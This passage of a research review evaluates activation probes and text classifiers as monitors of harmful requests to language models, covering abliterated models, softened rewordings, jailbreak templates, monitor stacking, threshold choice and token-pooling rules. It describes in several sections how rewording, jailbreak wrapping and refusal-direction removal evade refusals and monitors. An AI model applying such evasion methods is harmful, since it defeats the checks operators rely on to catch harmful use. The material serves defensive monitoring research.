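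Lee and colleagues also tested three base models, which had received no safety training. Probes separated the same requests almost as well in these models (AUROC 0.907 to 0.944) as in the chat models built on them (0.946 to 0.976). This supports premise 1, because a model that hasn't learned to refuse can't be representing harmfulness only through its refusals. It also makes it less surprising that probes still work after refusal is weakened or removed, since most of what they read was there before the safety training. But the result doesn't show how much of what they read is harmfulness rather than topic and vocabulary, and a classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of about 0.84 on the same requests.

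### Abliterated models

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared base, chat and abliterated versions (edited to remove the refusal direction) from four model families. The 12 models had 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. For each model, Llorente-Saguer found a harm direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. He took the maximum of each activation entry over all the request's tokens, leaving out the chat template.

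The paper's headline result is that the abliterated models matched the chat models to within 0.003 AUROC. Its detailed results show slightly larger gaps, up to 0.007 for Qwen2.5, when each model has its own optimised direction. Both figures are small, but they come from directions refitted to each model. A monitor already in service would keep its old direction. The paper also tests that case, using a difference-of-means direction taken from the chat model. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

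| Model | Chat model | Abliterated, frozen direction | Abliterated, refitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.975; 64% | 0.963; 52% | 0.961; 51% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.987; 82% | 0.985; 80% | 0.984; 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.988; 83% | 0.988; 75% | 0.988; 70% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.979; 75% | 0.974; 69% | 0.977; 71% |

The frozen direction did about as well as a refitted one, so abliteration hardly changed how these models encode the information. Recall fell in all four families, by 2 to 13 percentage points, though AUROC changed little. These recall figures are imprecise, because with 750 harmless test requests the threshold depends on the seven or eight that score highest. They also rely on a new threshold for each model, so they don't show whether the old one would still work. Larger versions of Qwen3.5 gave similar results. At 9 billion parameters, the frozen direction caught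 89% of harmful requests in the chat model and 86% in the abliterated one.

The paper reports no refusal rates for the abliterated models, which came from a public repository, so it is unknown how often each one still refused. The results therefore show that a probe can still detect harm after the edit, but not how many answered requests it would catch.

In one test, Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction and the refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on forced-choice moral questions barely changed. Across three chat models, newly trained probes for moral content were 100% accurate both before and after the removal. Probes with a perfect score can't reveal a small loss, though, and moral content is broader than the harmfulness of a request.

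### Two directions 73 degrees apart

Llorente-Saguer also asked whether the harm direction is separate from the refusal direction. This test used the four chat models, this time with the chat template included. It compared the harm direction, taken from the maximum over tokens, with the refusal direction, taken as the difference of means at the last template token in the same layer. The angle between them was about 73 degrees on average (a cosine of about 0.29), so the two overlap only slightly.

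To test the overlap, Llorente-Saguer removed the template-token direction from the stored activations and fitted new probes. At the last template token, AUROC dropped by between 0.19 and 0.40, and in Llama it fell from 0.999 to 0.601. With the maximum over tokens, AUROC changed by at most 0.02. This helps explain why the frozen directions still work after abliteration, since they make little use of the direction it removes.

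This is weaker evidence that the model represents harm and refusal separately. Each direction also ranked requests well when Llorente-Saguer applied it to the other kind of activations, with AUROC from 0.91 to above 0.99. Two directions can therefore be far apart and still provide much the same information about a request. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the measurements can't show whether the two methods read one feature in different ways or two separate features. Removing a direction from stored activations also can't show what later layers would have done without it.

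In Gemma-3, a frozen direction failed even though the information survived. Chat training rotated the model's harm direction by 73 degrees (unrelated to the earlier 73-degree angle). At a 1% false-alarm rate, the base model's direction then caught only 17.5% of harmful requests in the chat model, while the chat model's own direction caught 75%. In the other three families, the direction rotated by 17 to 39 degrees, and AUROC fell by at most 0.01. Turning a base model into a chat model is a much larger change than a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and Cao and colleagues found no such failure at the last request token of a larger Gemma-3 model. Developers should still expect to train a new probe when they replace one chat model with the next.

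### Changing the model and changing the request

These results support premise 3 for changes to the weights, most clearly at the last request token. The information remains readable there, usually by the same probe, after the model has stopped acting on it. This is useful to a provider that fine-tunes models for customers and runs them itself. It doesn't help much against people who download a model and abliterate it, because they can run it without the probe.

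Fine-tuning or abliterating the model can't affect a separate text classifier, because the classifier doesn't use the model's activations. On Llorente-Saguer's test requests, with 1% of harmless requests flagged, WildGuard caught more than 99% of the harmful ones, Llama Guard 3 caught 93%, and ShieldGemma caught 30%. Llorente-Saguer's optimised directions averaged 80%. Surviving a change in the model's weights therefore gives a probe no advantage over a text classifier, though a probe does have a lower running cost.

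The probes' survival is also little evidence that they would detect disguised requests. Fine-tuning leaves the user's words unchanged, so the probe can still read the tokens that made a request recognisable, but rewording the request changes those tokens. Llorente-Saguer used only plainly worded single requests in English, and names adversarial prompts as the most likely place for the method to fail. Cao and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks either, but they did find that the miss rate depends heavily on which requests are tested. At the last request token, none of the 84 versions with weakened refusal made the frozen probe miss more than 3% of the harmful requests in the main test. On the original models, with unchanged weights, it missed between 49% and 73% of the harmful requests in an unseen collection.

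## Whether probes catch the harmful requests that the model answers

Premise 3 is that whatever defeats the refusal leaves the harm representation intact. Rewording a request is a harder test of this premise than changing the model's weights. It also allows a test of premise 4, that a probe catches the harmful requests that the model answers at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

### One request in three wordings

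In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and had a language model write two more versions of each, so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. In the paper's example, the indirect version asks how a character in a story might take financial advantage of an elderly neighbour, and the blunt version asks for a plan to rob an old woman.

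Two people checked 100 of these sets. One judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97 sets, and the other judged that they did in all 100. They often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt versions, so comparisons with the indirect version are the most reliable.

Karne sampled eight responses from Gemma-4-31B to every version of each request and counted a version as answered if at least one response complied. The model answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one. For 297 of these, two automatic graders still both rated at least one answer harmful when they compared it with the original request.

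Karne then tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Three read Gemma's activations and four read only the text. The table shows the results for the indirect versions, of which the model refused 307 and answered 340.

| Monitor | What it reads | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
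| Linear probe | Last request token | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | Every token, with learned weights | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | Last request token | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

The three activation monitors caught more of the refused requests than any of the four text classifiers did, but fewer of the answered requests than three of those classifiers. This makes the monitors less useful as a second safeguard, which is needed mainly for the harmful requests that the model answers.

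The probe's position made little difference. A linear probe caught 17% of the harmful requests that the model answered when it read the last template token, and 21% when it read the last request token. Zhao and colleagues' account predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is much smaller than the gap in detection rates between refused and answered requests.

A looser threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless prompts. With 10% of harmless prompts flagged, the linear probe still missed 107 of the 344 harmful requests that the model answered when they were worded more softly, and Latent Guard missed 170. The number of misses also depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. When Karne set the 1% threshold on a different collection of real conversations, the linear probe's misses rose from 270 to 326.

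The refused and answered requests in the table are different requests, so severity could explain part of the gap. Gemma may answer the milder requests, which the monitors may be less likely to flag. Karne split the text classifiers' results into eight categories of harm and found a pooled ratio above 1 in each, which makes severity a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Comparing each request with its own softer version avoids this problem.

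### How softer wording lowers the harm reading

Karne measured the harm reading at the last token of the request, in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. On this scale, Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1.

| Requests | Harm reading |
|---|---|
| Blunt, refused | 4.9 |
| Indirect, refused | 3.1 |
| Indirect, answered | 1.2 |

For the 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly, the harm reading fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations between the blunt version and the softest version that the model answered, and the refusal reading at the last template token fell by 5.7. Each request is compared with itself, so a difference in severity can't explain the drop. Karne selected these requests because the model's response changed, so the drop is probably larger than for a typical request.

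For this kind of rewording, premise 3 fails at the position where Zhao and colleagues located harmfulness. The wording that gets past the refusal also pushes many requests below the probe's threshold, even though no one has tampered with the refusal or the probe.

Text classifiers have a similar weakness. Karne computed the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt wording, then added that change to its activations while it processed indirect requests. With the text unchanged, the share of answered requests that it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A change computed the same way from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to treat blunt wording itself as a sign of harm, though this was one intervention on one classifier.

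More elaborate jailbreaks can lower the harm reading too. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (*Understanding Jailbreak Success*, 2024) applied 25 kinds of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests and studied the attempts that worked on four chat models. They derived a harmfulness direction from harmful questions paired with harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks scored noticeably lower on this direction than the plain requests did. The effect was strongest in Vicuna 13B and weak in MPT 7B.

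Jailbreaks that lowered the reading more did not consistently succeed more often. One role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests to Qwen1.5 14B but lowered the reading comparatively little, while prompts that hid the request among harmless writing tasks lowered it most but weren't the most successful. Some jailbreaks therefore seem to work mainly by means other than lowering the reading, which leaves a signal that a probe could detect. *HARC* found similar variation among the three jailbreaks it compared.

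The study provides limited evidence about the last request token for two reasons. First, Ball and colleagues read the activations at the tag that closes the user's instruction. This tag is part of the template, and other research links it to refusal. When they built the direction from all the tokens instead, the drop was smaller in three of the four models. Second, they measured only successful jailbreaks, so failed ones may lower the reading just as much.

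If harm readings fall, a probe could instead be trained to detect prompts that get past the model's refusals. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes at the final token of the prompt to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. Their data were 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made by applying attack methods to 300 harmful requests. Accuracy was above 80% in three of their five models and at least 70% in the other two. Such a probe would complement refusals well, because it is trained to detect the requests that refusals miss. But when Kirch and colleagues left an attack method out of the training data, the probes' accuracy on it was often below chance and typically averaged less than 70%. The probe may therefore give little protection against a new method.

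### Stacking monitors

Karne tested whether each monitor in a pair would catch requests that the other missed, using all 21 pairs of the seven monitors and the 344 requests that the model answered when they were worded more softly. A pair flagged a request if either monitor did. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent.

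The overlap was fairly small, however. The largest excess was 23 requests, for WildGuard with Qwen3Guard. The false-alarm budget had a larger effect. Keeping a pair's combined false alarms at 1% requires stricter thresholds for both monitors, so each catches less on its own.

| Monitors, at 1% false alarms in total | Requests missed, of 344 | Missed if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 153 | – |
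| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 163 | 149 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Latent Guard | 190 | 192 |
| WildGuard and the linear probe | 210 | 195 |
| Linear probe and attention probe | 276 | 261 |

Latent Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard missed requests almost independently of each other, yet together they missed 37 more than gpt-oss-safeguard did alone. A second monitor that fails independently still has to catch enough answered requests to justify its share of the allowed false alarms, and Latent Guard didn't. All seven monitors combined missed 184 requests at the same 1% false-alarm rate. For some pairs, averaging the two monitors' scores worked better than flagging a request when either monitor did, but only WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard beat the best single monitor this way, missing 133 requests.

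Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against a model with no safeguards, and the two runs succeeded on much the same harmful goals, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of their seven safeguards had failures that were measurably more correlated than that, although the estimates for individual pairs were imprecise. This fits their other evidence that much of the overlap comes from how easy each goal is to reach. Estimates based on testing the safeguards one at a time were too optimistic. They implied that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

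Attackers who optimise their prompts against a probe can also evade it.

### Detection at the refusal's false-alarm rate

Mishra and colleagues measured the matched-rate gain on 2,248 reworded requests whose surface pointed towards the wrong class.

| Kind of request | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Slang, misspellings, technical terms and similar changes | 662 | – |
| Persuasive framing that makes the request sound legitimate | 750 | – |
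| Jailbreak wrapping | 300 | 300 |
| Ordinary instruction with one or two alarming words | – | 236 |

The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The next table gives the median share of harmful requests that each detector caught across the 15 models, with its false-alarm rate matched to the rate at which the model refused harmless requests.

| Detector | What it reads | Training examples per class | Harmful requests caught |
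|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | – | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard | Last request token | 100 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard | Last template token | 100 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe | Last request token | 2,000 | 31.5% |
| Small neural network | Last request token | 2,000 | 36.0% |
| Word-count classifier | Text | 2,000 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | Text | 2,000 | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | Text | 2,000 | 34.9% |
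| Llama Guard 3 | Text | Trained separately | 39.5% |

Latent Guard did clearly worse than the refusal in 13 models and clearly better in none when it read the last request token, but when it read the last template token, it did better in 12 and worse in none.

The sentence-embedding classifiers are the fairest comparison for the probes because they are the same kind of classifier and learn from the same examples, but their input is a vector that a small separate model computes from the request. On average, they did about as well as the probes at the last request token, so most of what the probes detected there was available from the text without the large model's activations.

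Persuasive framing was the exception. It reduced Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37 in all 15 models, and more training examples didn't fix this. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class lost almost no AUROC. On framed requests, its AUROC was 0.11 higher than the corresponding embedding classifier's, with a clear advantage in every model. This is good evidence that activations at the last request token contain some information about harm beyond what a simple text classifier finds.

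Latent Guard also did poorly on requests in jailbreak wrapping. Mishra and colleagues tested it at its published threshold on harmful and harmless requests in the same kind of wrapping. With Qwen3-32B, it missed 80% of the harmful requests and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. With Gemma-3-12B, it missed 11% and flagged 79%. The two error rates totaled between 78% and 96% in every model, compared with 100% for random flagging. A new threshold would mostly reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

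### Why the readers that beat the refusal also follow it

Mishra and colleagues compared all 38 of their readers on the disagreement statistic Π, which measures how closely a score follows its own model's decisions, and on the matched-rate gain over the refusal.

| Coupling to the decision | Median gain over the refusal |
|---|---|
| Π of 0.18 or less | At most +0.03 |
| Π of 0.25 or more | +0.04 to +0.10 |

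No reader had a Π between those of the two groups. All the readers in the second group were at the last template token, but four probes at that token, trained on larger sets of harm labels, were in the first group. Within each position, the relationship between coupling and gain was weaker.

A probe that reads a model's refusal decision can detect more harmful requests than the model refuses, partly because the probe's score keeps information that a yes-or-no refusal loses. A model may give a hedged or partial answer even when it is strongly inclined to refuse, and a probe that reads this inclination will give the request a high score.

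Another reason is that the study recognised refusals by matching a fixed list of phrases. An external language model checked 264 replies to harmful requests, 135 of which the list had counted as answers. Only 13 of the 135 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals worded differently from the phrases on the list. Much of the probe's gain therefore comes from requests that the model had already handled at least partly safely.

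The phrase list made the opposite mistake on requests with persuasive framing. Of 39 replies it counted as refusals, only 17 were, because the model often apologized and then partly helped.

The audit sampled from all answers, not just those to requests that Latent Guard flagged. Mishra and colleagues also read the openings of 12 replies to flagged requests. Two were refusals phrased differently, about half were hedged or sanitised, and in three or four the model complied outright. So some of the extra catches are real failures of the model, but the sample is too small to estimate the proportion.

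The researchers then trained probes on more examples labelled for harm. The extra examples should increase the gain if it comes from reading harm, and reduce it if it comes from reading the model's decision whether to refuse.

| Linear probe at the last template token | 100 examples per class | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 40.3% | 35.8% | 30.1% |
| Gain over the refusal | +0.082 | +0.032 | −0.025 |
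| Models where it clearly beat the refusal | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Models where it clearly did worse | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The gain fell as the probe became less coupled to the decision. Latent Guard's averages stay close to the refusal direction however many examples it gets, and it kept a gain of 0.074 with 2,000 examples per class. This is strong evidence that the advantage of the last template token over the refusal comes mainly from the decision. But it doesn't show that the extra training made the linear probe a worse second safeguard.

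### What a probe can add without a gain

The matched-rate gain doesn't measure how much a probe adds to the refusal, as the example of monitors A and B showed. The title of the study by Mishra and colleagues states that faithful monitors "work no better than the model's own behaviour". This is true of the readers they tested when each replaces the refusal, but it doesn't establish how much those readers would add to the refusal.

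The paper gives, for each model, the share of answered requests that Latent Guard catches at the last template token. The last column below combines this share with the refusal rate.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Gain | Answered requests caught | Stopped by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64% | −0.031 | 12% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28% | +0.039 | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | +0.111 | 18% | 44% |
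| Gemma-3-27B | 32% | +0.163 | 27% | 50% |

With Llama-3-8B, the gain is negative, but the monitor still raises the share of harmful requests stopped from 64% to about 68%. The model already refuses 15.5% of the harmless requests and the monitor flags the same share, so the combined system would block between 15.5% and 31% of them, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

Across all 15 models, Latent Guard at this position caught a median of 18% of the answered requests, and Llama Guard 3 caught 19%. The probability that the model's first token begins a refusal caught only 6%. The problem with the labels affects these figures too, since many of the "answers" were not harmful.

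The results on persuasive framing allow a rough estimate for readers at the last request token. The models refused 4.7% of these requests, while some of the readers caught up to 26%. Even if such a reader caught every refused request, it must also have caught about

(0.26 − 0.047) / (1 − 0.047) = 0.22,

or 22%, of the answered ones. The inputs are medians over models, so this is only approximate. It is close to the 21% to 24% that Karne found for activation monitors on indirect requests, with a different model and a different set of harmless prompts. The same readers compare less well on slang, misspellings and similar changes, where the models refused 65% of the harmful requests and most readers at the last request token caught between 30% and 62%.

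Catching about a fifth of the answered harmful requests is a modest but real contribution. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and the model answers 53% of those, as Gemma did with the indirect versions. Out of a million requests, the linear probe at Karne's threshold would catch about 110 harmful ones that the model answers and flag 9,990 harmless ones, or roughly 90 false alarms for each extra catch. That rate might be acceptable for a first filter that sends flagged requests to a better classifier, but not for a monitor that blocks them.

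Many requests also got past every safeguard in the comparison. For each of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, between 366 and 568 of the 750 requests with persuasive framing got what the phrase list counted as an answer, and neither Llama Guard 3 nor Latent Guard, at either position, flagged them.

Some of these requests may be recognisable from their text. Mishra and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that receives a written definition of harm and returns a probability. At the same false-alarm rate, Jev caught 52% of the answered requests. It costs more to run than a probe because every request needs a separate paid call, but its result shows how much the cheaper monitors miss.

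### Which harmless requests set the threshold

Probes can catch far more of the harmful requests that the model answers if the threshold comes from easier harmless examples. When Mishra and colleagues set it on plainly worded harmless requests, a probe trained on 2,000 examples per class flagged 72% of the answered harmful requests that used persuasive framing and 79% of those wrapped in a jailbreak. It also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded requests.

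Whether an operator can accept that depends on how common such harmless requests are. If they make up 2% of harmless traffic and the probe flags 1% of the rest, the overall false-alarm rate is only about 1.7%. A general assistant might have traffic like that, but a service for security researchers or crime writers probably wouldn't. The estimate may be optimistic even for general traffic, because Karne set thresholds on real conversations, where the probes caught far fewer of the harmful requests that the model answered.

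The probe's results depend on the kind of harmless requests used to set its threshold, as well as their difficulty. With the threshold set only on harmless instructions containing alarming words, the linear probe at the last request token caught 47 percentage points more harmful requests than the model's refusals did. But it also flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak wrapping. The probe had learned, partly from similar examples in its training set, not to flag harmless requests because of alarming words, but it had not learned to do the same for unusual formats.

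Legitimate requests about dangerous topics pose another difficulty for probes, because an analyst examining a malicious program in an authorised investigation uses much the same vocabulary as someone who wants to spread it. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair shared a topic and had a similar form, but one asked for a harmful action and the other for legitimate help. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them.

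The main probes were difference-of-means directions, trained in five models on ordinary harmful and harmless requests. Their AUROC was at least 0.996 on similar requests but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in these pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. They flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, so results on that popular test gave almost no indication of the high false-positive rate on the pairs.

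Schwarz also trained other kinds of classifier on the same activations. These flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. The main probes scored the harmful request above its partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs, but no single threshold worked across topics.

Training on matched pairs largely solved this in the three models where Schwarz tried it. AUROC rose to at least 0.98 on held-out pairs and stayed between 0.93 and 0.98 on two other sets of pairs. But a word-count classifier trained on matched pairs reached 0.955, and the activations added no measurable information beyond the text classifiers. Schwarz also didn't record which requests the models would answer, so the study is evidence about the false-alarm half of premise 4 but not about whether probes complement refusals.

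Karne found a similar benefit from better training data when he fine-tuned the text classifier Qwen3Guard. The table shows the classifier's recall on indirect requests that the model answered, and its false-alarm rate on harmless requests that were also worded indirectly.

| Training data | Answered requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% |
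| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% |

When only the harmful examples included indirect wording, the classifier learned to treat that wording as a sign of harm. Using all three wordings for both harmful and harmless examples removed most of the false alarms and kept most of the improvement. But adding harmless examples that resemble harmful ones can lower recall. When Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench to the harmful requests in their original wording, recall on answered requests fell to 4%, because the classifier learned to discount indirect wording.

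Karne did not retrain any of the activation probes in this way. A probe at the last request token might improve as much as Qwen3Guard did, but its output would still depend on how much of the protected model's representation of harm remains under the softer wording.

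## Combining readings from every token of the prompt

A probe that reads one token can detect only what attention has carried there from the rest of the prompt. For a short question, that is usually most of the meaning. In a long prompt, the last token's vector is the same size, but it may have to represent pasted documents, instructions and a role-play scene as well as the harmful request. The model also doesn't need to gather every detail at the last token, because attention can retrieve details from earlier tokens when the answer needs them.

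Pooling combines scores or activations from many tokens into one score, so a probe can use the request's own tokens wherever they appear. The results of SALO, which scans every token, suggest that this could help against jailbreaks that add text around a request.

### What a probe at the final token misses

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) measured how much a single-token probe misses when a jailbreak surrounds the request. Its probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system that switches on a separate refusal component only if a probe at the final token of the prompt fires.

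Doda used three chat models and trained the probes only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda then tested the probes on harmful requests from SorryBench, both unchanged and inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench, which produced 900 jailbreak prompts. The test also included harmless prompts from XSTest that sound alarming.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
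|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes flagged at least 96% of the plain harmful requests in two other collections, so the unfamiliarity of the requests doesn't explain the drop. A lower threshold would catch more jailbreaks, but the probes already flag 23% to 36% of the XSTest prompts.

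A wider probe didn't reliably help. These probes first reduce the activations to 64 numbers, and Doda raised that to as many as 1,024. Jailbreak detection rose from 72% to 78% in Llama, barely changed in Mistral (87% to 88%), and fell from 64% to 56% in OLMo3.

The probe's geometry may explain this. A probe with 64 numbers responds to only 64 directions in the activations and ignores everything perpendicular to them. Doda calculated the share of squared length that lies within those 64 directions. It was 9% to 13% for the average difference between harmful and harmless training prompts, but 2.4% to 3.5% for the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. A random direction would have a share of about 1.6% (64/4,096), because Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 entries. The probe therefore picks up only slightly more of what distinguishes the missed jailbreaks than it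 would of a random difference. Widening the probe doesn't fix this, probably because the training set contains no jailbreaks that would teach it to use the directions that distinguish them.

### Scoring every token with the same probe

Doda then applied the unchanged probe at every token of the missed jailbreaks. The original request appeared word for word in 87 of Llama's 250 misses, 65 of Mistral's 118 and 127 of OLMo3's 328. In all of these cases, the probe fired somewhere within the request. Its highest score there averaged 0.998 in Llama, compared with 0.17 at the final token. Doda concludes that the probe fails because of where it reads, and that the evidence of harm is still available earlier in the prompt.

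Taking the highest score over all tokens flagged every jailbreak in all three models, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. In Llama, the highest score in an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, the same as for the embedded harmful requests. A high score within a request is therefore poor evidence that the probe has detected harm there. Harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates would have been a useful control.

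One cause is that Doda's probes learned only from final tokens, and activations elsewhere in a prompt differ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar problem with other concepts, such as truthfulness. Directions fitted at the last token had a lower AUROC in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10, when the maximum score over all tokens replaced the last token's score. These directions therefore don't transfer to other tokens, but a probe trained on all tokens might still work.

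A maximum also becomes less reliable as prompts get longer. If each harmless token has a probability ε of scoring above the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the probability that a harmless prompt of n tokens triggers an alarm is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.1% and tokens are independent, the chance that at least one token in a harmless prompt crosses the threshold is 2% for a prompt of 20 tokens and 63% for one of 1,000. Neighbouring tokens have similar scores, so the real chance rises more slowly with length, but a threshold that suits short prompts can still be far too low for long ones.

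### A model of the whole sequence

Doda also tried a detector that takes account of how activations develop over the prompt. It works in four steps:

1. Take the activations at the tokens of plain harmful and harmless training prompts, and use principal component analysis to reduce each vector to the 64 directions along which the activations vary most.
2. Fit a hidden Markov model to the harmful prompts. This model assumes that each token is in one of two hidden states, that each state produces vectors with its own average and spread, and that the state changes from one token to the next with fixed probabilities.
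3. Fit a second model of the same kind to the harmless prompts.
4. For a new prompt, compare how probable the two models make the sequence of vectors in the user's text.

If z₁, …, z_T are the reduced vectors at T tokens, the score is

s = (1/T) [ log p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z₁, …, z_T) ].

Suppose a prompt has four tokens, with a log-probability of −200 under the harmful model and −206 under the harmless one. The difference is 6, so the sequence is about 400 (e⁶) times as probable under the harmful model. Dividing by the number of tokens gives a score of 1.5. Without this division, longer prompts would tend to get more extreme scores. Doda chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the plain training prompts, without using jailbreaks or XSTest prompts.

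| Model | Missed jailbreaks recovered | All jailbreaks flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 236 of 250 (94%) | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 106 of 118 (90%) | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 310 of 328 (95%) | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence model beats the final-token probe on both kinds of error. Doda still presents it as a diagnostic rather than a detector ready for use, and warns against treating its hidden states as real safety states inside the language model.

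Jailbreak templates make prompts much longer and stranger than the plain requests in XSTest, and a prompt unlike anything in the training data can score high for reasons unrelated to harm. Doda checked whether the score follows length and found rank correlations between −0.03 and 0.48 within each kind of prompt, but these don't show whether length helps to separate jailbreaks from XSTest requests. Hu and colleagues had a detector that flagged every jailbreak but did no better than chance on XSTest. Doda's model does far better than that on XSTest, but without a test on harmless requests in the same templates, it isn't clear how much of its success on jailbreaks comes from recognising harm.

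### The main pooling rules

If each hidden Markov model had only one state, Doda's score would simply be an average of separate scores for each token. Most pooled probes are of this simpler kind. They score each token and then combine the scores by a fixed or learned rule. Let s(t) = w · h(t) be the score of token t in a prompt of n tokens. McKenzie and colleagues compared these five rules with a probe that reads only the last token:

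| Rule | Score for the prompt |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) Σ s(t) |
| Maximum | max s(t) |
| Softmax weighting | Σ a(t) s(t), where a(t) = exp(s(t)/φ) / Σ exp(s(u)/φ) |
| Learned attention | Σ a(t) (v · h(t)), where a(t) = exp(q · h(t)) / Σ exp(q · h(u)) |
| Maximum of rolling means | The highest mean of s over any T consecutive tokens |

Softmax weighting gives high-scoring tokens more weight. It behaves like the maximum when φ is small and like the mean when φ is large. Learned attention uses one set of weights, q, to determine how much a token counts and another, v, to determine whether it raises or lowers the score.

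Three invented prompts show how the rules differ. The first is harmless and has eight tokens, including an alarming word that scores 5. The second also has eight tokens, including a harmful phrase of three tokens that score 3 each. The third has 100 tokens and contains the same phrase. All other tokens, including the last token of each prompt, score −1. In all three cases, φ = 5 and T = 3. Learned attention is assumed to have trained well, so that q · h is 3 on the harmful phrase and 0 elsewhere, and v · h equals s.

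| Rule | One alarming word, 8 tokens | Harmful phrase, 8 tokens | Harmful phrase, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.88 |
| Maximum | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Softmax weighting | 0.93 | 1.29 | −0.74 |
| Learned attention | −0.25 | 2.69 | 0.53 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The maximum detects the phrase in a prompt of any length, but it gives the harmless prompt the highest score. The mean and softmax weighting rank the short prompts correctly but miss the phrase in the long one. Learned attention does better, although its score also falls as the prompt gets longer. Rolling means preserve the phrase's full score and reduce the isolated word's score to a third of that.

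### Short and long inputs

McKenzie and colleagues tested conversations of up to about 4,000 tokens. Learned attention, softmax weighting and the mean did best, with small differences between them, and the mean did best when there were few training examples. The two rules based on a maximum came close only on a set of doctor-patient conversations, possibly because specific words reveal the stakes there.

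Even a probe that reads every token can miss a harmful request. McKenzie and colleagues wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand to test the attention probe. One asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street, and the harmless first half lowered the score. In another, the word "jammer" raised the score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", which an attacker can easily add, and classified the prompt as low-stakes.

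Kramár and colleagues tested Google's Gemini probes on much longer inputs. They inserted requests for help with cyberattacks at the beginning or end of a large body of code, or just before its last part. The harmless long prompts, also mostly code, averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Except where the table notes otherwise, they had trained the probes only on much shorter prompts.

| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
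|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum of rolling attention averages | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum in training and use, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

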